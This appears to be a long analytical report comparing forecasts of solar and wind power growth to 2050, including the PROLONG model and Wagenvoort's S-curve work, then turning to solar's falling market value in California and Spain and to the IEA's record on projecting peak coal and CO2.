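| 15 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 28.8 |
| 30 | 9.9 | 89.0 |

After ten years the curves are only 17% apart, with the lower one growing by about 28% a year and the higher one by 34%. That difference in growth is hard to detect because, in Wagenvoort's data, the yearly growth of solar output has typically differed from its average by 20 percentage points or more. A real forecaster also doesn't know k, and a low saturation level with slightly faster early growth can fit the data as well as a high one with slower growth.

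Wagenvoort found that the resulting errors are not evenly split between too high and too low. In each of 10,000 simulations, Wagenvoort generated 50 yearly observations from a known logistic curve, added random errors of about 10%, and fitted a new curve to the result. When the data ended at 5% of the saturation level, the median estimate of that level was 40% of the true value. The bias persisted until output had reached 30 to 40% of saturation. Another common fitting method had a smaller median error, but half of its estimates were either less than a fifth of the true level or more than 20 times it.

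Wagenvoort suggests this bias helps explain why official forecasts of renewables have been too low. That is plausible for forecasters who fitted S-curves to early data, but it cannot explain the flat lines in the IEA's scenarios, because the agency derived those from assumptions about policies and costs.

The thesis also offers a correction. Early data give good estimates of the growth rate and the size of the random errors, so Wagenvoort uses these to generate artificial data with a known saturation level, measures how far a standard fit underestimates that level, and scales up the real estimate accordingly. For solar capacity, the corrected curve reaches about 9,000 GW in 2030, five times the 2024 level. Reaching that would require installing roughly 1,200 GW a year from 2026 to 2030, twice the current rate. The correction removed most of the bias in simulations with errors of 10%, but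 solar's errors are about five times as large, and Wagenvoort warns that the method works less well on noisy data. For solar, it has probably raised an estimate that was too low to one that is too high.

### A forecast from national records

Jakhmola and colleagues try to avoid the problem by studying individual countries. Solar power is at an early stage worldwide, but its growth has already peaked in some countries, so their records contain information about later stages that the world total lacks.

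The researchers divide national growth into phases. Deployment is slow and erratic at first, then accelerates at take-off, typically when solar power supplies about 1% of a country's electricity. A 2021 study led by Aleh Cherp found that solar power had taken off in 31 of the 60 largest countries. Using data up to 2023 and a larger sample, Jakhmola and colleagues count 90 countries where it has.

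After deployment accelerates, many countries go through a long period of fairly steady growth, in which deployment slows and then speeds up again, often after a change of policy. The researchers call each burst of growth a pulse. In Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China, wind or solar power grew faster after the first pulse than during it, while in Mexico, the United States, India and Japan later growth was similar or slower. Growth on a textbook S-curve slows permanently after the acceleration, so a forecaster who fits a single S-curve during a pause will mistake the pause for saturation.

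National records also help because they allow a more reliable measurement than the saturation level. On a logistic curve, the largest yearly increase is

G = k × L ÷ 4

Estimates of L change a lot as new data arrive, but estimates of G are fairly stable in countries that have passed their peak.

To turn national records into a global forecast, the researchers built a model called PROLONG. For each technology, they simulated 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries of realistic sizes. Deployment in each country takes off in its own year and then follows either one S-curve or two in succession, with random variation. Because the researchers know the outcome in each simulated world, they can cut its history short, fit curves to the incomplete national records, and see which early patterns go with which global outcomes.

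The researchers find these patterns with a random forest, a machine-learning method made up of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the simulated worlds by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the typical national growth rate is above a certain level. The inputs are the median and spread of k and G across countries, the number of countries past their peak, and those countries' share of the world market. The researchers then enter the real national data to get a range of values for the global k and G, which they use to draw global curves that start at today's output.

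| Share of world electricity | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, 2030 | 8.5% | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Solar, 2040 | 9.7% | 19.6% | 35.4% |
| Solar, 2050 | 9.8% | 20.8% | 46.5% |
| Onshore wind, 2030 | 11.5% | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| Onshore wind, 2040 | 15.1% | 22.8% | 33.6% |
| Onshore wind, 2050 | 16.1% | 25.6% | 47.1% |

Jakhmola and colleagues tested PROLONG by giving it only data up to 2015 and comparing its projections for 2023 with those from simple curves fitted to the world total.

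| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Solar | Onshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 12% | 13% |
| Logistic curve | 1.5% | 5% |
| PROLONG, median | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Actual | 5.3% | 7.0% |

PROLONG was much more accurate than either simple curve. The logistic curve's solar forecast was less than a third of the actual figure, as expected from the bias that Wagenvoort describes. PROLONG also beat simple curves in tests on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones.

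Jakhmola says in Chalmers University of Technology's press release about the study, *Computational “time machine” shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target*, that the backtest "gives us real confidence in the projections going forward". The backtest justifies some confidence in the projections for the next few years, but eight years is a short test for a forecast that runs 27 years beyond its data, because curves with very different saturation levels can stay close together for eight years. The researchers also trained three versions of the model for each technology and kept the one that did best in backtests, which makes the results look somewhat more accurate than a true forecast would have been.

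The long-range solar forecast has a more specific weakness. Its median rises by only 1.2 percentage points between 2040 and 2050 because the curve has by then almost reached a ceiling of 21%. Jakhmola and colleagues derive this ceiling from their estimates of k and G and caution against treating it as firm. The 2050 median is practically equal to the ceiling, so it is just as uncertain. The levelling off also fits poorly with their evidence that national growth often resumes after a slowdown.

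Solar power is ahead of the median projection so far. A logistic curve with that projection's ceiling and growth rate gives a share of about 7% in 2025, when the actual share was a little over 8%. If solar output rises by 600 TWh in 2026, as the IEA expects, the share will be close to 10%. It would then need to grow by only about 0.6 percentage points a year to reach the median for 2030, less than half the recent pace.

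### A forecast from 120 older technologies

Wagenvoort and three co-authors, including Lafond and Farmer, who also worked on the cost backtests, looked for evidence about saturation in technologies that have already reached it. They collected 1,362 records of how technologies spread and kept the 120, from canals to mobile phones, that had reached at least 80% of their estimated saturation level.

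The curve that worked best overall was the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which biologists also use to describe growth:

yearly growth rate = k × (1 − (Y ÷ L)^β)

Y is current output, and β sets the shape of the curve, which is logistic when β is 1. The researchers chose a β of 2/3, so growth slows earlier. When output reaches 10% of saturation, the growth rate has fallen to 78% of its initial value, compared with 90% on a logistic curve. Yearly increases peak at 46% of saturation, compared with 50% on a logistic curve.

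After the researchers rescaled the 120 records to a common size and speed, this one curve explained 93% of the variation. This is a fit in hindsight, because they had to know where each technology levelled off to rescale its record. That level is what a forecaster most wants to find out, and it can differ greatly between technologies whose growth follows the same curve.

The researchers use Bayesian statistics to make forecasts. They start with a prior, a broad set of assumptions about which growth rates, saturation levels and error sizes are likely, based partly on the 120 technologies. They then give more weight to the combinations that fit the solar record well. Finally, they extend the weighted curves into the future to get a range of outcomes with a probability for each.

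They backtested the method from several stages of growth. When they started from 5% of saturation, the median error was less than a factor of two, even decades ahead. The forecast ranges were somewhat too narrow, especially at the top, so the researchers widened them to match past errors. Only 68 of the 120 technologies had enough early data for the test from 5%. Solar power may also be at an earlier stage, since the researchers estimate that it has reached about 2% of saturation (90% range 0.3 to 14%).

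In two backtests on energy technologies, the median forecasts erred in opposite directions. With data up to 2010, the median forecast for solar output was too low, and actual output in 2024 was only just inside the 95% range. With data up to 1974, the median forecast for nuclear power in 2024 was about 11,000 TWh of useful energy, more than four times the actual 2,500 TWh, which was in the lower tail of the 95% range. A forecaster using this method in 1974 would have overestimated nuclear power much as planners did at the time.

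Wagenvoort and co-authors forecast that solar power will deliver 80 petawatt-hours (PWh, a thousand TWh) of useful energy in 2050, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. For wind, they forecast 5 PWh, with a range of 4 to 17.

Solar growth had barely slowed by 2024, the last year in their data, so the saturation level comes largely from the prior, as the thesis acknowledges. To test the prior's influence, the researchers tried a more pessimistic one, in which the most likely saturation level was only six times current output. The median for 2050 fell modestly, from 80 to 63 PWh. Within the model, a low saturation level would have slowed growth by now, so the data are evidence against it. They do much less to rule out high levels, and the top of the range is almost six times all the useful energy that people consume today. The model allows this because it sets no limit on how much energy people want.

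The choice of technologies probably makes the forecast too optimistic. All 120 technologies spread widely enough to leave a long record, so products that stalled early are largely missing. Wagenvoort acknowledges this bias and got similar results when repeating the backtests on a less strictly selected set of 154 technologies, but the larger set still cannot include failures that nobody recorded.

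### The forecasts on one scale

Jakhmola and colleagues forecast a share of electricity, while Wagenvoort forecasts an amount of energy. Comparing them requires an assumption about how much electricity the world will generate in 2050. If generation grows by 2.6% a year from 31 PWh in 2024, it will reach about 60 PWh. PROLONG's median for solar is then 12.5 PWh, which looks like about a sixth of Wagenvoort's 80 PWh.

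But Wagenvoort's figure excludes energy lost in power lines and appliances. By the thesis's conversion, useful energy is about 78% of the electricity that panels generate, so supplying 80 PWh of useful energy requires generating about 102 PWh. The table gives both forecasts in PWh of electricity generated in 2050.

| | PROLONG, median | PROLONG, 90% range | Wagenvoort, median | Wagenvoort, 90% range |
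|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 12.5 | 6–28 | 102 | 17–600 |
| Wind | 15 (onshore only) | 10–28 | 6 | 5–22 |

The solar ranges overlap between 17 and 28 PWh. An outcome in this overlap would be unusually high for PROLONG and unusually low for Wagenvoort, but consistent with both forecasts.

If solar output kept rising by about 600 TWh a year, as it did in 2025, it would grow from about 2.7 PWh in 2025 to nearly 18 PWh in 2050. That is 30% of the assumed total, at the edge of this overlap, and it is above PROLONG's median but much closer to it than to Wagenvoort's. The yearly increase would have to average about 400 TWh to reach PROLONG's median and about 4,000 TWh, more than six times the 2025 increase, to reach Wagenvoort's.

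For wind, the order is reversed. PROLONG's median is more than twice Wagenvoort's, even though PROLONG leaves out offshore wind. So neither method is consistently more optimistic about renewables than the other.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap arises because one group forecasts a share of electricity, which cannot exceed 100%, and the other forecasts an amount of energy, which has no such limit. Wagenvoort also applied the Oxford method to solar's share of all useful energy and got a median of just over 50% for 2050. PROLONG's median is 21% of electricity alone. These shares aren't strictly comparable, but they differ by a factor of at least 2.5, compared with eight for the output forecasts. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the disagreement, but far from all of it.

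Wagenvoort's median of 102 PWh for solar output in 2050 also implies a very large increase in electricity use. Even if solar were the world's only source of electricity by then, total generation would have to grow by 4.7% a year from 2024. Demand grew by 4.4% in 2024 and 3.3% in 2025, according to figures in the thesis. At 3.5% a year, total generation would reach about 76 PWh in 2050. To use more than that, people would have to electrify transport and industry very quickly or find large new uses for cheap power. Making hydrogen is one possible use, but the record of electrolyser projects gives little reason to expect it on that scale soon.

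The groups also disagree about wind because they interpret a slowdown differently. The growth rate of wind power has started to fall. If wind follows a single S-curve, it is approaching its ceiling, and Wagenvoort's median estimate is that it has already reached 43% of that level. Jakhmola and colleagues treat such slowdowns as possible pauses between pulses. Their backtest supports this interpretation for the years up to 2023, when a logistic curve underestimated wind. Cost trends support Wagenvoort's ordering, since solar power is getting cheaper much faster than wind.

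National data have advantages, but they may make PROLONG's solar forecast too low. Countries whose growth has already peaked installed many of their panels when panels cost several times as much, so countries that start now may reach higher peaks. Jakhmola and colleagues assume that growth works in broadly similar ways in early and late adopters, which is doubtful for a technology whose price has fallen so far. China also counts only once in medians across countries, although it installs more than half of the world's new solar capacity.

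Wagenvoort's global data have the opposite problem. They give China its full weight, so the exceptional Chinese boom of 2023 and 2024 comes at the end of the record, where it can suggest that growth isn't slowing. As Wagenvoort points out, the sum of two S-curves need not be an S-curve, so the global total may not follow one even if each country does. PROLONG has this problem too, because its global projection is also a single logistic curve.

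The groups also compare solar power with different things. Jakhmola and colleagues use the history of wind and solar, which already reflects the effects of local opposition, permits and weak grids. Many of Wagenvoort's 120 technologies faced few such obstacles. For example, people could buy a mobile phone without local approval or a grid connection. But solar panels are small and mass-produced, and in that respect they are more like phones than power stations. The evidence doesn't show whether this similarity matters more than the difference in obstacles.

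### Comparison with the UN climate scenarios

Both groups compared their forecasts with the scenarios in the IPCC's 2022 report and came to nearly opposite conclusions. Wagenvoort's median forecast for solar in 2050 is about ten times the scenarios' median of 7.7 PWh of useful energy. Jakhmola and colleagues find that solar is growing roughly as it does in scenarios that are likely to keep warming below 2°C. In those scenarios, the median solar share of electricity is 12% in 2030 and 27% in 2050, compared with 12% and 21% in PROLONG. In scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the solar share is already 23% in 2030, above PROLONG's 95th percentile.

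There is independent evidence that some of the scenarios restrict renewables too tightly. Wagenvoort points to a group of scenarios in which the modellers capped the rise in the renewable share of electricity at 1.4 percentage points a year. The actual share has grown faster than that since 2022.

Wagenvoort used the Oxford forecast to filter 1,189 of the scenarios. A scenario passed if its combined solar and wind share of electricity stayed within the forecast's 95% range in 2030 and every ten years after that. By 2050, 339 scenarios remained. More than 80% of the scenarios that passed keep warming below 2°C, but almost none keep it below 1.5°C. The median net-zero date of 2068 and the 10% chance of net zero before 2050 also come from this filter.

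These percentages are weak evidence about the climate. They count scenarios, and modelling teams did not select those scenarios to represent likely futures. The warming in each scenario also depends on assumptions about farming, forests and removing CO2 from the air, which the filter doesn't test. Many scenarios passed only because a lot of wind made up for too little solar. When Wagenvoort required each technology to match its own forecast, only 30 scenarios passed up to 2050. Under a stricter rule of this kind, the median net-zero date moved from 2068 to 2050. Thirty scenarios are too few to make 2050 credible, but such a large shift makes 2068 hard to rely on too.

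The groups also disagree about the COP28 pledge to triple renewable capacity by 2030. Jakhmola and colleagues estimate that meeting it would require getting 19% of the world's electricity from solar and 16% from onshore wind, shares near the 95th percentile of their projections. In major economies, solar would have to grow two to five times as fast as it has recently, and wind 1.4 to 3 times as fast. Jewell says in the Chalmers University of Technology press release that the pledge "would require everything to go extremely well in all countries". Wagenvoort's corrected S-curve meets the target, but only with the 9,000 GW of solar that now looks unattainable.

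Governments defined the pledge in gigawatts, and by that measure it looks closer to being met than PROLONG implies, since the Energy Transitions Commission expects a shortfall of only about 8% of the target. But if solar panels make up for missing wind turbines, the world could nearly triple its capacity and still get much less clean electricity than the pledge seems to promise.

### What to watch before 2030

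Solar output in 2030 will be a useful test of the two forecasts. If total generation is about 37.5 PWh that year, PROLONG's median is 4.6 PWh of solar and its 95th percentile is 6.8 PWh. Wagenvoort's median is slightly above the roughly 10 PWh in the Oxford researchers' Fast Transition scenario. If solar output grows by 600 TWh a year, it would reach 5.7 PWh in 2030, or about 15% of electricity, which is slightly above PROLONG's 75th percentile but not much more than half of Wagenvoort's median.

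Any figure above 7 PWh would be strong evidence against PROLONG. Output would have to rise by more than 900 TWh a year on average from 2026 to reach that level, so yearly installations would have to start growing again soon. A figure below 6 PWh would be weaker evidence against Wagenvoort's median, because solar growth has varied so much in the past that several slow years could be a temporary dip. It would also be compatible with the lower part of Wagenvoort's range.

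Trends in individual countries may be informative sooner. In PROLONG's central projection, solar's share of electricity never grows by more than about 1.5 percentage points a year in any large region. India's electricity planners aim for about 2.4 points a year up to 2030. If India and several other large, sunny countries reach and sustain such rates, the early adopters will have been a poor guide to how fast later ones can grow. China will test the theory of pulses: if its installations recover after the drop in 2026, the drop was a pause, but if they keep falling, a ceiling becomes more likely.

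Wind could give a clear result even earlier. PROLONG's median for onshore wind in 2030 is about 5 PWh, with a narrow range of 4.3 to 6.3. Wagenvoort's median for all wind power is only about 6 PWh in 2050. If onshore wind follows PROLONG's median until 2030, it alone will supply most of Wagenvoort's 2050 total 20 years early, and fitting single S-curves will have treated a temporary slowdown as a lasting limit. If wind levels off well below 4 PWh, PROLONG's forecast will have been too optimistic about the technology for which it had the most historical data.

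## Solar power's falling market value in California and Spain

How much solar power the world will have in 2050 depends partly on how much the owners of new panels can earn. Solar panels in a region all produce the most around midday, so adding more lowers the price of electricity in the hours when every solar farm is selling. The levelised cost of electricity (LCOE) does not reflect this fall in price, so new solar farms can become worse investments even as their LCOE falls every year.

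### How added panels lower the price

Economists measure this effect with the value factor:

value factor = average price earned by solar ÷ average market price

The average in the numerator gives more weight to hours when panels produce more. If the value factor is 100%, a MWh of solar power earns as much as a MWh from a plant that runs steadily around the clock.

In most power markets, every seller in a given hour is paid the price charged by the most expensive plant needed to meet demand. Suppose this price is $10 per MWh for each GW of demand that solar panels don't meet. The table shows three hours of a day in this market, first with few panels and then with four times as many.

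| Hour | Demand (GW) | Solar, few panels (GW) | Price (dollars per MWh) | Solar, many panels (GW) | Price (dollars per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 6 | 1 | 50 | 4 | 20 |
| Noon | 10 | 2 | 80 | 8 | 20 |
| Evening | 8 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

With few panels, the market price averages 70 dollars and solar earns the same, so its value factor is 100%. With many panels, the market price averages 40 dollars but solar earns only 20, so its value factor is 50%. Solar output quadruples, but total solar revenue rises by only 14%, from 210,000 to 240,000 dollars. To stay equally profitable, solar farms would have to cut their costs by 71%. A falling value factor is bad for investors but not necessarily for society, because electricity buyers gain from the lower prices.

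Prices can also drop below zero. According to ESS News' *Batteries reshape solar pricing in California market*, many solar farms receive a tax credit or a contract payment for each MWh they produce, so they can pay someone to take their power and still make money. If the price falls low enough to cancel out the credit or payment, they cut some of their output, which grid operators call curtailment.

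### Predictions from 2013 and 2016

Hirth (2013) predicted in *The market value of variable renewables* that solar power in north-western Europe would earn 50 to 80% of the average price once it supplied 15% of electricity. Wind power would fall to that level when it supplied about 30%, because its output is spread over more hours.

A similar decline had already begun in Germany. Hirth found that the value factor of German solar power fell from 133% to 98% as solar's share of electricity rose from zero to 4.7%. The value factor started above 100% because demand is higher during the day than at night. If the decline had continued in a straight line, solar power's market value would have reached zero at a share of about 18%.

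Sivaram and Kann (2016), in *Solar power needs a more ambitious cost target*, argued that solar farms would need to cost only $0.25 per watt by mid-century to stay competitive. They drew on several studies of how solar power's value falls as its share of supply grows. In one study of California, solar power at 50% of supply was worth a quarter of what it had been worth before anyone installed panels, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why solar power could hit a ceiling*.

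Sivaram and Kann's cost target no longer looks extreme. If it was set in 2016 dollars, it equals about 0.33 dollars per watt today, and the International Renewable Energy Agency projects a world average of 0.35 dollars per watt by 2035. But American solar farms still cost 1.22 dollars per watt in 2024. Even meeting the target will not be enough if solar power loses value faster than Sivaram and Kann expected.

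### What solar power is worth in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid for about 80% of the state's electricity demand. *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) compares the value of solar power with that of steady, round-the-clock supply in CAISO and other American markets. The table gives three of its results for 2024, with values in dollars per MWh. The central plains market stretches from North Dakota to Oklahoma.

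| Market | Solar share | Value of solar | Value of steady supply | Value factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (CAISO) | 30% | 18 | 61 | 30% |
| Texas | 10% | 24 | 29 | 83% |
| Central plains | 1% | 60 | 33 | 181% |

These values include capacity value, which is what a power source is worth for being available when supply is tight. Solar power now has little capacity value in California because supply is tightest after sunset. S&P Global (2025) forecasts that 1 GW of solar panels there will count as 384 MW of dependable supply in 2026 and 42 MW in 2035.

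Hirth's value factor counts only energy. Market prices in California averaged about 41 dollars per MWh in 2024, so the factor was at most about 45%. This is slightly below Hirth's range for a 15% share, but California had twice that share, so Hirth's prediction was about right or a little too pessimistic. The California study cited by Sivaram and Kann was probably too optimistic. If solar power in California started at a value factor of 133%, as in Germany, a quarter of its starting value would be 33%. The study projected that solar would fall to that level at a 50% share, but it had already done so by the time its share reached 30%.

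New solar farms in the region have typically signed contracts at 20 to 30 dollars per MWh since 2021, so buyers were paying more than the 18 dollars the power was worth in 2024. Cheap natural gas lowered all electricity prices that year, which made the gap unusually wide.

Curtailment has also increased. California's grid operator curtailed 3.4 TWh of solar and wind power in 2024, 29% more than the year before, and solar made up 93% of it, according to PV Tech's *Solar, wind curtailment in California up 29% in 2024* (2025). That was still only 3.7% of solar output. Texas, with a third of California's solar share, curtailed 7.1%, mainly because power lines out of the western part of the state were full. Curtailment can therefore result from too little transmission capacity as well as too much solar power.

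### Batteries in California since 2020

Battery capacity on California's grid grew from about 500 MW in 2020 to 13,000 MW at the end of 2024, according to CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025). By September 2026 it had reached 17,300 MW. The batteries charge around midday, which raises the price that solar farms earn, and discharge in the evening and, increasingly, through the night.

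In 2025 this seemed to be working. CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) found that negative prices were about 20% less frequent than in 2024, even though California's solar output grew by 11%. Then curtailment set new records in spring 2026. The table compares the two years, using CAISO's *Key Statistics* (2025) and *Key Statistics* (2026).

| Solar and wind power curtailed (GWh) | 2025 | 2026 |
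|---|---|---|
| January | 130 | 27 |
| February | 503 | 243 |
| March | 919 | 774 |
| April | 738 | 1,460 |
| May | 452 | 1,449 |

In the first three months, curtailment was a third lower than a year earlier, probably in part because of batteries. Modo Energy's *CAISO batteries earned $1.9/kW in February 2026* (2026) attributes a 168% rise in midday charging prices in February to a battery fleet that had grown by 42% in a year. But in April and May, the surplus was far more than the batteries could absorb. The average price in southern California for on-peak hours, which run from early morning to late evening, fell by 81% to $2.80 per MWh in May, according to S&P Global's *CAISO sets wind, solar peak records on increased capacity, favorable weather* (2026).

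Grid Status' *Batteries Boom but Solar Slides in CAISO* (2026) reports that California's solar farms delivered about 1,800 MW less at noon in April 2026 than a year earlier, although the state had more panels. The company, which tracks grid data, attributes the drop to several causes. Power lines from the sunny inland areas to the coast were congested, a nuclear reactor that had been offline the previous April was running, and new wind power was arriving from New Mexico. Neighbouring states had also built more solar farms. California had exported power at midday in April in the previous three years, but in 2026 it imported it. Some of these causes are temporary, so data from one spring may exaggerate the trend.

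Wasting some solar power in spring is often cheaper than storing all of the surplus. California curtailed an average of 49 GWh a day in April but only 5 GWh a day in August. At the 2024 American price of 458 dollars per kWh for batteries at solar farms, enough storage for an average April day would cost about 22 billion dollars, and much of that storage would have no surplus to store in late summer.

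Solar panels can also keep replacing fossil fuels when prices are low. EIA's *Solar generation in CAISO surpassed natural gas* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, reports that gas-fired generation in the first five months of 2026 was 60% lower than in the same months of 2024. Solar output rose by 21% and battery discharge tripled. Imports also doubled, so solar power and batteries did not replace all of that gas.

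### What batteries add to the cost

Seel and colleagues estimate that adding a battery to a new American solar farm in 2024 raised the cost of its electricity by $36 per MWh, to $87, or $59 after tax credits. The average battery could deliver 57% of the solar farm's maximum output for 3.3 hours, which is about 1.9 kWh of storage for each kW of panels. A kW of panels averaging 25% of its maximum output produces 6 kWh a day, so the battery can shift a little under a third of that electricity to other hours.

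Falling battery prices reduce only part of the cost of a storage system. Packs for stationary storage averaged roughly $127 per kWh worldwide in 2024, just over a quarter of what American developers paid for a complete battery system. The rest includes power electronics, construction and grid connections.

A battery can be worth adding even when the whole project loses money. If a battery let a Californian solar farm earn the steady-supply price of 61 dollars per MWh, revenue would rise by 43 dollars per MWh, more than the battery's cost of 36 dollars. But 61 dollars is well below the project's full cost of 87 dollars and barely above its subsidised cost. These costs are national averages, and sunny sites have lower costs. Selling mainly in the evening could also earn more than the steady-supply price.

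Batteries also lower their own revenue, because charging raises the price they buy at and discharging lowers the price they sell at. In February 2026 Californian batteries earned 56% less per kW than a year earlier, though cheap gas was the main reason for lower evening prices. In 2025 they earned about $44 per kW from selling energy and helping to keep the grid stable. A battery with 3.3 hours of storage costs about $1,500 per kW at 2024 battery prices, so this revenue would return only about 3% of its cost a year. Owners depend on separate contracts in which utilities pay them to be available.

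### Spain

Solar panels supplied 18.4% of Spain's electricity in 2025, according to Particle News' *Spain's 2025 power mix reaches 55.5% renewables as solar sets new record*. In spring, when sunshine is plentiful and demand is low, the price earned by solar power fell from 61 euros per MWh in 2023 to 16.8 euros in 2025. Modo Energy's *What to Expect for Solar in Spring 2026* (2026) reports that the value factor fell from 83% to 54% over the same period.

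If both sets of figures cover the same months, the average market price fell from about 73 to 31 euros. On a logarithmic scale, that fall accounts for two thirds of the drop in solar's earnings, and the lower value factor accounts for one third. Solar power also helped to reduce the average price, but so did other things, such as cheaper gas after the energy crisis. A value factor of 54% is within the range Hirth predicted and far higher than the straight line through the German data implied.

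Early 2026 looked much worse. Spain had 397 hours of negative prices from January to March, compared with 48 in the same months of 2025 and 555 in all of 2025, according to data from the analytics firm Montel reported by pv magazine (2026). pv Europe (2026) puts solar's value factor in February at about 18%, down from 71% a year earlier, while Modo Energy's *European solar* (2026) puts the February 2026 figure at 9%.

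pv magazine names solar power as the main driver of the negative prices, while pv Europe blames the low value factor mainly on exceptionally strong hydropower. Hydropower is the more likely reason for the sudden change, since one year's new panels could hardly have caused so large a collapse in a winter month. April is a better guide to the effect of new panels. The value factor slipped from 30 to 28%, and hours of negative prices rose from 117 to 138.

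Investors have noticed solar power's falling market value. The average price in new long-term contracts for Spanish solar power fell by 16.6% in 2025 to 32.50 euros per MWh, compared with 49.70 euros in Germany, according to Diari Catalunya's *Prices for major solar electricity contracts in Spain drop to lowest level*. Spain in English (2025) reports that the value of early-stage renewable projects fell by more than 60% between 2021 and 2023. Spain still added nearly 9 GW of solar capacity in 2025, perhaps because developers had committed to many of those projects years earlier.

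Forecasters disagree about whether construction will stop. In April 2026, Modo Energy (2026) forecast that Spanish solar power would earn 16 euros per MWh in 2027 and that developers would then build no large solar farms for seven years. Modo Energy's *July 2026 Spain Forecast update* (2026) changed how the model represents the prices that solar farms bid. It forecast a price for 2028 about 6 euros higher than before, and total solar capacity of 89 GW by 2040, ten years earlier than in the April forecast. A forecast that changed this much in three months is weak evidence that Spanish solar power has reached its limit.

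Buyers are also moving away from solar farms without batteries, which made up more than 55% of the power contracts reported in Europe in 2025 but only about a third in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Grid links and flexible demand

Spain could export more of its midday surplus if it had stronger connections to France. DNV's *Power Markets Weekly* notes that limited capacity on this border often causes Spanish and Portuguese prices to differ from French ones, especially in sunny hours. But California has strong links to its neighbours, and they became less useful when those neighbours built solar farms too. Power lines help most when they connect places with different weather, time zones or sources of electricity.

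Customers can also move some of their consumption to midday, for example by charging cars at work. A study of California, summarised in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Solar Will Need to Cost 25¢ Per Watt by 2050*, estimated that demand responding strongly to hourly prices would prevent only 15% of the loss in value if renewables supplied 30% of electricity. In the same scenario, storage that cost 80% less than expected would prevent about a third. Even if the two effects added up fully, about half of the loss would remain.

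Variable output also limits how much wind power is worth building. In *The Optimal Share of Variable Renewables*, Hirth estimated that the most economical share of wind in north-western Europe was 20%, but would be 60% if the wind blew constantly. The estimate is uncertain and predates much of the fall in battery prices, but it shows that variability can matter as much as turbine costs.

### Winter at high latitudes

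Batteries are becoming good at moving solar power from noon to night. The think tank Ember estimates that batteries could shift 34% of the daily output of new solar panels to other hours in 2026 (Sánchez Molina, 2026, *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says*). Moving power from summer to winter is much harder. In Britain or northern Germany, panels produce several times as much in June as in December, when people need the most heat and light.

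The cost of storing each MWh depends on how often the owner uses the battery. If a battery costs $458 per kWh and its owner must recover 10% of that each year, charging and discharging it every day adds about $125 to each MWh it delivers. Charging it in summer and discharging it once in winter adds about $46,000 per MWh. Even at $70 per kWh, the average price of a stationary pack in 2025, this seasonal use would add $7,000 per MWh.

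Sunny countries near the equator, where much of the growth in electricity demand will occur, have little need for seasonal storage. Northern countries will need wind, hydropower, nuclear power or a fuel they can store for months. Way and colleagues' Fast Transition scenario relies on hydrogen-based fuel for this backup, but the electrolysers that would make it have not become cheaper outside China.

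## Forecasts that coal use and carbon emissions had peaked

Forecasters who underestimated solar power often underestimated coal as well. The IEA's 2018 outlook projected only a sixth of the solar panels installed in 2025. It also projected that world coal use would stay below its 2014 peak, but coal use has since set new records. Anyone who had foreseen the solar boom and concluded that coal use would be lower than the agency expected would have been wrong.

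### Announced peaks and what followed

World coal demand fell in 2015 and 2016, and energy-related CO2 emissions stayed flat for three years. Many analysts saw this as a turning point. Carbon Brief's *IEA cuts coal growth outlook in half as China peaks* (2016) reported that the IEA had come to believe China's coal demand peaked in 2013. In 2018 the IEA projected that world demand would level off around 5,400 million tonnes of coal equivalent (Mtce, a unit that adjusts for how much energy different coals contain). Evans's *Global coal use may have peaked in 2014* (2018) reported that the oil company BP also expected a peak.

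Coal demand had already started to rise again in 2017. In 2024 it reached a record 6,090 million tonnes of coal equivalent, according to *Global Energy is Shifting* (2025), a summary of IEA data by the campaign group Japan Beyond Coal. That is 13% above the level at which the IEA had expected demand to stay. The IEA's more pessimistic 2013 projection, that coal use would grow by 15% by 2040, has been closer so far.

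Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led the International Energy Agency (IEA) to make bolder projections. Evans (2022), in *In-depth*, reports that the agency expected fossil fuel use to peak within five years, even if countries missed their climate pledges. It projected that coal use would fall back within a few years, gas would level off by the end of the decade, and oil would level off in the mid-2030s. It expected CO2 emissions to peak in 2025 (IET, *Russian fossil fuels to fall as world turns to cleaner energy*, 2022). A year later the agency projected an earlier peak for oil, so that all three fuels would peak before 2030 (Evans and Viisainen, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030*, 2024).

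| Edition | Projection | Data so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | China's coal demand peaked in 2013 | New records in the early 2020s |
| 2018 | World coal demand stays below its 2014 peak | Record in 2024 |
| 2022 | Coal demand falls within a few years; CO2 peaks in 2025 | Coal record in 2024; CO2 undecided |
| 2023 | Coal, oil and gas each peak before 2030; CO2 peaks by 2025 | Undecided |
| 2024 | Coal demand falls from about 2025; CO2 peaks in 2025 | Coal emissions still rising in 2026; CO2 undecided |
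| 2025 | CO2 peaks soon, at just over 38 billion tonnes | Undecided |
| 2026 | CO2 may have peaked in 2025 | Undecided |

The coal projections have the worst record. In edition after edition, the agency has expected coal use to start declining soon, and in 2025 it raised its near-term projection for coal by about 6%, as Evans reports. Its projected date for the CO2 peak has held up better, staying at or near 2025 since the 2022 edition, and the data do not yet contradict it.

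The agency's defence that its scenarios are not forecasts does not apply to its market reports on coal, which do contain forecasts. In *Coal 2018*, according to Carbon Brief, the agency expected demand to "remain stable" until 2023, but by 2023 coal use was at a record high.

In the 2018 outlook's main scenario, total CO2 emissions rose slowly until 2040 because oil and gas use kept growing. The agency has made much larger errors of this kind. In 2002 it projected that China's CO2 emissions would stay below those of the United States until 2030, but China overtook the United States within about five years.

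### Growth in demand and growth in clean power

Whether fossil power falls depends on a subtraction:

change in fossil generation = growth in demand − growth in clean generation

The world generated about 31,000 TWh of electricity in 2024. If demand grows by 3% a year, clean sources must add about 930 TWh in the first year just to keep fossil generation level, and the required addition grows each year as total demand does. The table shows how much difference the growth rate makes. Its last column assumes that clean sources add 1,000 TWh every year.

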